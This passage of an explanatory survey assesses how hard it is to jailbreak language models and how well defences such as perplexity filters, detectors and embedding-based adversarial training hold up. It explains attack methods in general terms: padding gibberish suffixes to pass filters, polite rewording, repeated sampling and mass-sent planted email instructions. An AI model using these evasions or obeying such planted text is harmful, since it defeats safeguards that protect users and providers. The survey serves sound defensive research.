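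*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compares attacks devised by people with attacks proposed by an automated system. The system chose and applied the attacks in every case, so no human attacker took part. Its success rate was 75 per cent with only the human-devised attacks and 78 per cent with only its own. With both, the rate was 82 per cent according to the paper's table and 86 per cent according to its text. The system's ideas were therefore about as useful as the human ones, and they were not simply copies, because combining the two raised the success rate.

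Averages can also hide what the best people can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that open competitions attract many beginners, whose failures pull down the average, and that an automated attempt costs far less than a human one. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. Four people each supplied one of the four most widely successful families of attack. Rando and colleagues' claim is about the worst inputs anyone can find, so the relevant comparison is between the best people and the best machines.

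The newest automated attackers are models trained specifically for the task. Dziemian and colleagues mention one called Shade, which developers use to test leading models. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks for new goals stated in ordinary language. They tested it against only three models and used automatic judges to decide what counted as a success. The results show that a small model can learn the task, but not whether it would beat a skilled person.

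The claim therefore still looks right for suffix searches against closed models, because they mostly fail. It is too broad for attackers that are themselves language models, which match or beat ordinary human attempts in some tests. Settling the rest would require giving human experts and a trained model from 2026 the same targets, time and money, and none of these studies did that. The distinction between human and automated attacks is also becoming less clear, since Hofer and colleagues gave TAP's attacker a list of strategies that people had already found.

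### Trying again

An attacker can also repeat a failed request. A chatbot picks its tokens partly at random, so the same request may succeed later, as may a slightly reworded version. Dziemian and colleagues list this kind of sampling among the automated methods, citing Hughes and colleagues (2024).

Luo and Han's baselines show how effective repetition alone can be. They sent the plain request up to 80 times and counted it as a success if any reply was harmful.

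| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 11% | 9% |

Repeating an attack brings diminishing returns, because easy requests succeed within a few attempts and others almost never work. Against GPT-3.5, the success rate was 46 per cent after five attempts and 67 per cent after eighty. If every request had the same chance on each attempt, the five-attempt rate would imply a chance of about 12 per cent per attempt, and eighty attempts would succeed on practically every request.

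The share of requests that still fail on GPT-3.5 after N attempts follows a power law closely:

$$\text{share still failing} \approx 0.54 \times \left(\frac{N}{5}\right)^{-0.18}.$$

Each doubling of the number of attempts removes about 12 per cent of the remaining failures. If this pattern continued, an attacker would need more than a thousand attempts per request to succeed on 80 per cent of the requests, but this estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from only four data points.

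A mixture of easy and hard requests can produce such a curve even though each request follows the ordinary rule for repeated chances. If a request has a chance p per attempt, it survives N attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average over all requests is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N \, dp = \frac{1}{N+1},$$

which is a power law for large N. When more of the requests have a chance close to zero, the curve falls more slowly, as it did for GPT-3.5.

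Two attacks with nearly the same success rate per attempt can pose different risks. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on GPT-5, TAP attacks built for a single task succeeded in 4.5 per cent of tests, and those built for many tasks in 4.7 per cent. But over repeated runs, the single-task attacks succeeded at least once on about 14 per cent of the task combinations, compared with 30 per cent for the multi-task attacks. An attacker who would accept any victim can choose the attack that works on more combinations, but one with a particular victim in mind needs an attack that works on that victim's task.

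For an attacker with many possible victims, a low rate is easy to live with. Suppose someone sends a planted instruction to 10,000 people whose assistants read their email, and it works 0.5 per cent of the time, the rate for the most resistant model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The attacker can expect 50 successes. This holds even if some assistants are much harder to fool than others, as long as the average is right. (It may well be lower in practice, because participants in the competition could see the conversation they were attacking.)

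Repeated attempts from a single chatbot account are riskier for the attacker, because the provider can see many versions of the same forbidden request. The table lists each limit on an attacker, the kind of attack it encourages, and that attack's drawbacks.

| What the attacker lacks | Attack that suits the situation | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The target's weights and gradients | Build the prompt on an open-weight model and rely on transfer | Hours of computing, and frequent failure on unrelated models |
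| A practice model similar enough for transfer | Search on the target, using the scores it returns | Many paid queries, and dependence on scores the provider can withdraw |
| Any score from the target | Have a language model revise readable prompts after each reply | Fees for the attacking and judging models, refusals by the attacker's own model, and false successes |
| Enough queries for an automated search | Use a skilled person's ideas or an existing template | Expert time, and templates that stop working once developers train against them |
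| Any view of the victim's assistant | Practise on one's own account or a cheaper sibling model, then plant the text | No feedback, and failure if the victim's set-up differs |
| A prompt that works reliably | Repeat the attempt, or send it to many victims | Diminishing returns on hard targets, and a growing record of the attempts |

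## Does the difficulty of the search protect deployed models?

The difficulty of the search protects deployed models somewhat. An attacker who cannot find a working prompt with an acceptable amount of effort will give up or choose another target, and a provider can make the search harder still. But the difficulty described so far applies mainly to searches over tokens, and attackers have other methods. The difficulty also hinders developers, who need to find adversarial prompts to test and train their models.

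### The price of a suffix

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, one of the first studies of defences against GCG, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) made the case for relying on the amount of computation an attack needs. They estimated that attacks like GCG need 100,000 to a million times as much as attacks on image classifiers. They proposed limiting attackers in experiments by the number of times they may run a model, since a limit on pixel changes like 8/255 makes no sense for text. Their own attacker had 513,000 runs. By this standard, a defence that multiplies the computation an attack needs is worth having even if someone with enough money could beat it.

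A provider can further slow a search on its own model by limiting queries. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 candidates, which would take more than eight months from an account limited to 1,000 messages a day, and the provider would see a stream of near-identical gibberish long before the run finished. The same limit hardly affects an attacker who revises readable prompts, because a method such as TAP needs only about a hundred messages. Query limits therefore work best against searches like GCG, which were already the least practical.

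### Filtering out gibberish

A perplexity filter is meant to catch the gibberish that token searches usually produce. The filter runs a language model over the prompt and averages the negative log probability of each token, given the tokens before it. A prompt of n tokens passes if

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) < T,$$

where T is a threshold that the developer chooses. (Perplexity itself is e raised to this average.) If each token in an ordinary question has a probability of about 5 per cent, the average is 3. If each token in a suffix has a probability of one in 60,000, the average is 11.

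An attacker can hide a short suffix behind a long ordinary passage. If the passage has 100 tokens that score 3 on average and the suffix has 20 that score 11 on average, the whole prompt averages only 4.3 and would pass a threshold of 6. A windowed filter prevents this by checking short stretches separately, so a stretch inside the suffix still scores 11.

Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the filter with five open chatbot models. They set each threshold at the highest value among the harmful requests in AdvBench, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter without a suffix. The windowed filter, which checked ten tokens at a time, caught every prompt that GCG produced. The basic filter missed 1 per cent on one model and none on the others. But both filters detect strange text and let all the plain harmful requests through, so the model still has to refuse those.

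Honest users also write strange text. On a set of normal instructions, the basic filter flagged about 6 per cent of prompts on average and the windowed filter about 9 per cent, with rates ranging from 2 to 16 per cent across models. If a service received a million honest messages and 1,000 attacks a day (invented figures), the windowed filter would flag about 89,000 honest messages, so at least 98 per cent of its alarms would be false. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject such a large share of honest prompts. They suggested putting flagged prompts through further checks instead. For example, another model could paraphrase the prompt, which tends to keep an honest request's meaning but disrupt a tuned string of tokens.

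They also gave the attacker a chance to adapt, by adding the filter's score to the loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{perplexity}}.$$

With α at 0.1, nearly all the prompts passed the basic filter, but only about 20 per cent passed the windowed one. At this setting, the attack succeeded about as often with the suffix as without it. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32 to 52 per cent and the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter from 17 to 32 per cent. An attack on images would probably satisfy both parts of such a loss easily, but GCG could not, and Jain and colleagues left open whether a better search would.

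Searches better at evading perplexity filters soon followed, such as BEAST, which favours likely tokens. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that BEAST got past their perplexity filter on a random sample of inputs. Prompts written by people or by language models get past such filters even more easily. Filtering still stops crude GCG attacks and takes little compute, but few attackers need to use those attacks.

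### Weak tests flatter a defence

A poor search can make a defence look good when it has removed no adversarial prompts. For example, a model might have a working prompt for every forbidden request, and a search might find one for 30 per cent of the requests. A defence that only makes the search less effective might cut this to 5 per cent. The attack success rate would fall by five sixths, but a better search could still succeed on every request. The better of two leading attacks failed on most of the tests with known solutions, which shows how large this kind of error can be.

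According to Jain and colleagues, many earlier defences for image classifiers cleaned up a picture before classification and worked by stalling the attacker's search, until attackers changed how they searched. One such defence was still unbroken when Jain and colleagues wrote, although two analyses suggested that this was only because attacking it took too much computation.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Milad Nasr and colleagues in October 2025, is the broadest test of whether language-model defences have the same problem. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. They had four classes of attack to choose from:

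- gradient methods, which search over tokens
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that score well
- a genetic search in which a language model suggests the changes
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

For each defence, they chose an automated attack they expected to work well. The table gives the highest success rate they report against each defence.

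| Type of defence | Defence | Automated attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
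| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | All cases |
| | MELON | 95% |

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show how misleading the original tests were. In the original test of MetaSecAlign, for example, a fixed set of attacks had a success rate of 2 per cent.

We can learn much less from these results about how much effort a real attack would take. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be beaten at all. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics cards can beat it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but a provider can't use it to estimate how many criminals would go to that trouble. Their attack on the detectors also had access to each detector's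 confidence score, which a provider can keep secret. Secrecy made a modest difference against MELON, where the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with it.

Gradient methods did well against RPO, at 96 per cent, but Nasr and colleagues still call them unreliable and recommend attacks that work with text directly. So discrete search has remained difficult, and the defences fell mostly to attackers who avoided it. On a selected subset of cases, the genetic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded every time. (That comparison sets hundreds of people against one algorithm.)

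Automatic judges can hide failures too. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will block the answers the judge would have counted as harmful. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score, even if both models miss the same harmful answers.

### Training without real prompts

Adversarial training, the defence that has worked best for images, requires new attacks throughout training. Each time the model's weights change, the old attacks become less informative, so the developer has to search again. This takes a few gradient steps for an image, but thousands of model runs per example with GCG, even with shortcuts. The difficulty of the search therefore hinders the developer as well as the attacker.

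Some researchers avoid the discrete search by attacking embeddings during training. A chatbot's users can't enter embeddings, but its developer can. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call their main method CAT. For a forbidden request x, it first looks for a small shift δ to the embeddings that makes a chosen harmful reply $\hat y$ as likely as possible:

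$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\ \ln f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta).$$

The limit ε applies to each token separately and was 5 to 10 per cent of the typical size of an embedding. Ten gradient steps are enough. CAT then changes the weights θ to lower

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*) + \ln f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big].$$

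The first term rewards the model for giving the safe answer $y$ despite the shift, and the second penalises it for the harmful reply. The last term covers ordinary conversations, $x_u$ and $y_u$, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

For the railway chatbot, x might be a question about tomorrow's last train, y a refusal and $\hat y$ the opening "My best guess is". If the model, given the shifted question, assigns the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the guess 0.5, the first two terms add up to 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the total falls to −4.5. The second term could keep falling without limit as the guess becomes less likely, so CAT largely stops rewarding further decreases beyond a cut-off.

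Xhonneux and colleagues needed 20 forward and backward passes to make one attack, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. One weight update took about 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, though R2D2 used batches four times as large. Over all of training, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO, a variant of CAT that keeps the model close to its original version instead of training it on ordinary conversations.

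In these tests, models trained against embedding attacks, which use inputs that no real text could produce, often resisted attacks written in real text too. PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request for another, succeeded on 40 per cent of requests against a model trained with R2D2 and 10 per cent against a comparable one trained with CAT. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted every attack in the main tests after training with CAPO. Another model did not improve when given the same training without the embedding attacks, so the attacks themselves seem to be responsible for the added resistance.

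But each of these rates comes from only 40 requests, and zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 7 per cent. PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B when they were trained with CAT rather than CAPO. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value implies that they calculated it from about four models.

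The training data left a more obvious gap because most of the forbidden requests were commands, and the models partly learned to refuse commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would answer if the request began with "Could you please". Polite phrasing could also get harmful requests answered. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their own models, although these refused far fewer harmless requests. Small shifts around each embedding don't cover different wording, so this kind of training depends on the developer thinking of enough ways to phrase a request.

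Later methods try to fill such gaps. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with some real text attacks and needs about as much computation as CAT. Stephen Casper and colleagues shift the activations in the model's inner layers instead of its embeddings. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues found that training on short suffixes can protect against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. If this holds widely, developers could train on short suffixes, which take less computation to find. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why robustness to shifted embeddings carries over to text.

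Nasr and colleagues did not test CAT or CAPO, but one of their arguments favours both. They argue that only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and then only to the kinds of attack used. The training defences they broke relied on fixed or weak examples. Embedding training offers little protection once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker can shift the embeddings much further than the training did. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) questions whether anyone can protect an open-weight model against this.

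### Does size help?

Larger models might be harder to attack even without added defences. Howe and colleagues tested this on models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly turned the models into classifiers, for tasks such as spotting spam or judging film reviews, because an attack's success is then easy to measure. They used GCG to attack each input separately with a ten-token suffix.

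Larger models resisted the attack better on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

Adversarial training helped much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues made 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST. The large models mostly resisted attacks when the attacker's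 text moved from the end of the prompt to a point 90 per cent of the way through, but no model did so reliably when the text moved to the beginning.

An attacker can respond by searching for longer. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2 per cent of the time as the developer trained more. The relationship was roughly

$$\text{attack computing} \propto (\text{training computing})^{s}, \qquad s < 1,$$

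for every size of model. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who quadrupled the training would force the attacker only to double the search. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

The developer's position may be better than this suggests. Training is done once and protects every conversation, whereas the attacker in this experiment had to spend more compute on each new input. Attacks on larger models also took more compute for a given amount of training, and Howe and colleagues think the advantage could eventually pass to the defender if that trend continues. They add that training with attacks that need less compute, like those on embeddings, might change the slope. The finding comes mostly from classifiers, though, so it applies more directly to the filters around a chatbot than to the chatbot itself.

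### Hours of expert work

For a deployed system, the most direct measure of difficulty is how long a skilled person needs to break it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports this time for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests and get answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute's experts attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. Breaking the first took ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

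That comparison shows the best progress, in one of the most heavily defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) compared different kinds of request to the same model. Jailbreaking it took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models with public weights were quick to jailbreak, since attackers can also switch off any filters around them.

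The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and found that more capable models were not much safer. In data from its competition with Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the progress to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and training. If he's right, the seven hours reflect the work that one company put into one category much more than the natural difficulty of searching text.

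Hours are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. They depend on who is attacking and what the attacker already knows, and a method that took seven hours to invent may take minutes to reuse. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

The 2026 figures suggest that developing a universal jailbreak still takes hours. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

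OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report from July 2026, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or about 80 years on a single chip. The company also tries to reproduce and fix each jailbreak that people report. But the automated search evidently missed some jailbreaks that a few experts could find. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of the card. OpenAI fixed those specific attacks, and the institute expected that further testing would find similar ones.

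OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the models' own refusals. OpenAI also uses classifiers, reviews conversations afterwards and treats suspicious accounts more strictly. It reports fewer unnecessary refusals as well, so the model has not simply become more reluctant to answer.

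These are the developer's own tests, and the lesson from the 12 broken defences applies to them. A model can do well on known jailbreaks because its developer trained it against them. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes two kinds of test, one that replays jailbreaks from earlier periods and one that runs new automated attacks. The second is much better evidence of robustness, but OpenAI's description doesn't make clear which kind the 91.5 per cent figure comes from. An outside estimate of the hours needed to break Astra would be more informative than another refusal rate.

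### What a higher price buys

People who value partial protection often compare it to layers of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, an idea that Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in *When Images Fool AI Models* in Communications of the ACM. If a refusal, an input filter and an output filter each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss one in a thousand. But attackers choose prompts because they get through, so the mistakes don't stay unrelated. Nasr and colleagues kept getting past combinations of detectors. They still recommend detectors as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attackers, and providers face many of those.

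An attacker's cost per answer also depends on how many times a jailbreak works before the provider blocks it. At an assumed £100 an hour, seven hours of expert work cost £700, which comes to £70 per answer if the jailbreak is blocked after ten uses, but only 70p after a thousand. Fast detection and repair can therefore matter as much as a difficult search. The same seven-hour search would protect an open-weight model less, because the developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

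Automation reduces C. The reinforcement-learning and genetic attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* replaced much of the expert's work with computing time, and AI agents have begun to improve the search algorithms. Repeated sampling needs hardly any skill. Developers can automate too, and they have the weights, the filter scores and time before release. But their task is harder because they must find and fix every important jailbreak, while an attacker needs only one. Davies reports that his team's attacks became more sophisticated each time the defences improved, and he thinks developers are a long way from stopping determined attackers.

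The extra hours still offer some protection. Almost anyone can spend ten minutes using a public method, but far fewer people can do seven hours of original specialist work, so a provider that makes such work necessary excludes most casual attackers. The UK AI Security Institute describes the benefit as an "adaptation buffer", the delay between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Hospitals, software companies and governments can use that time to prepare. The delay is unlikely to be long, because the institute estimated that open models were only four to eight months behind the leading closed ones.
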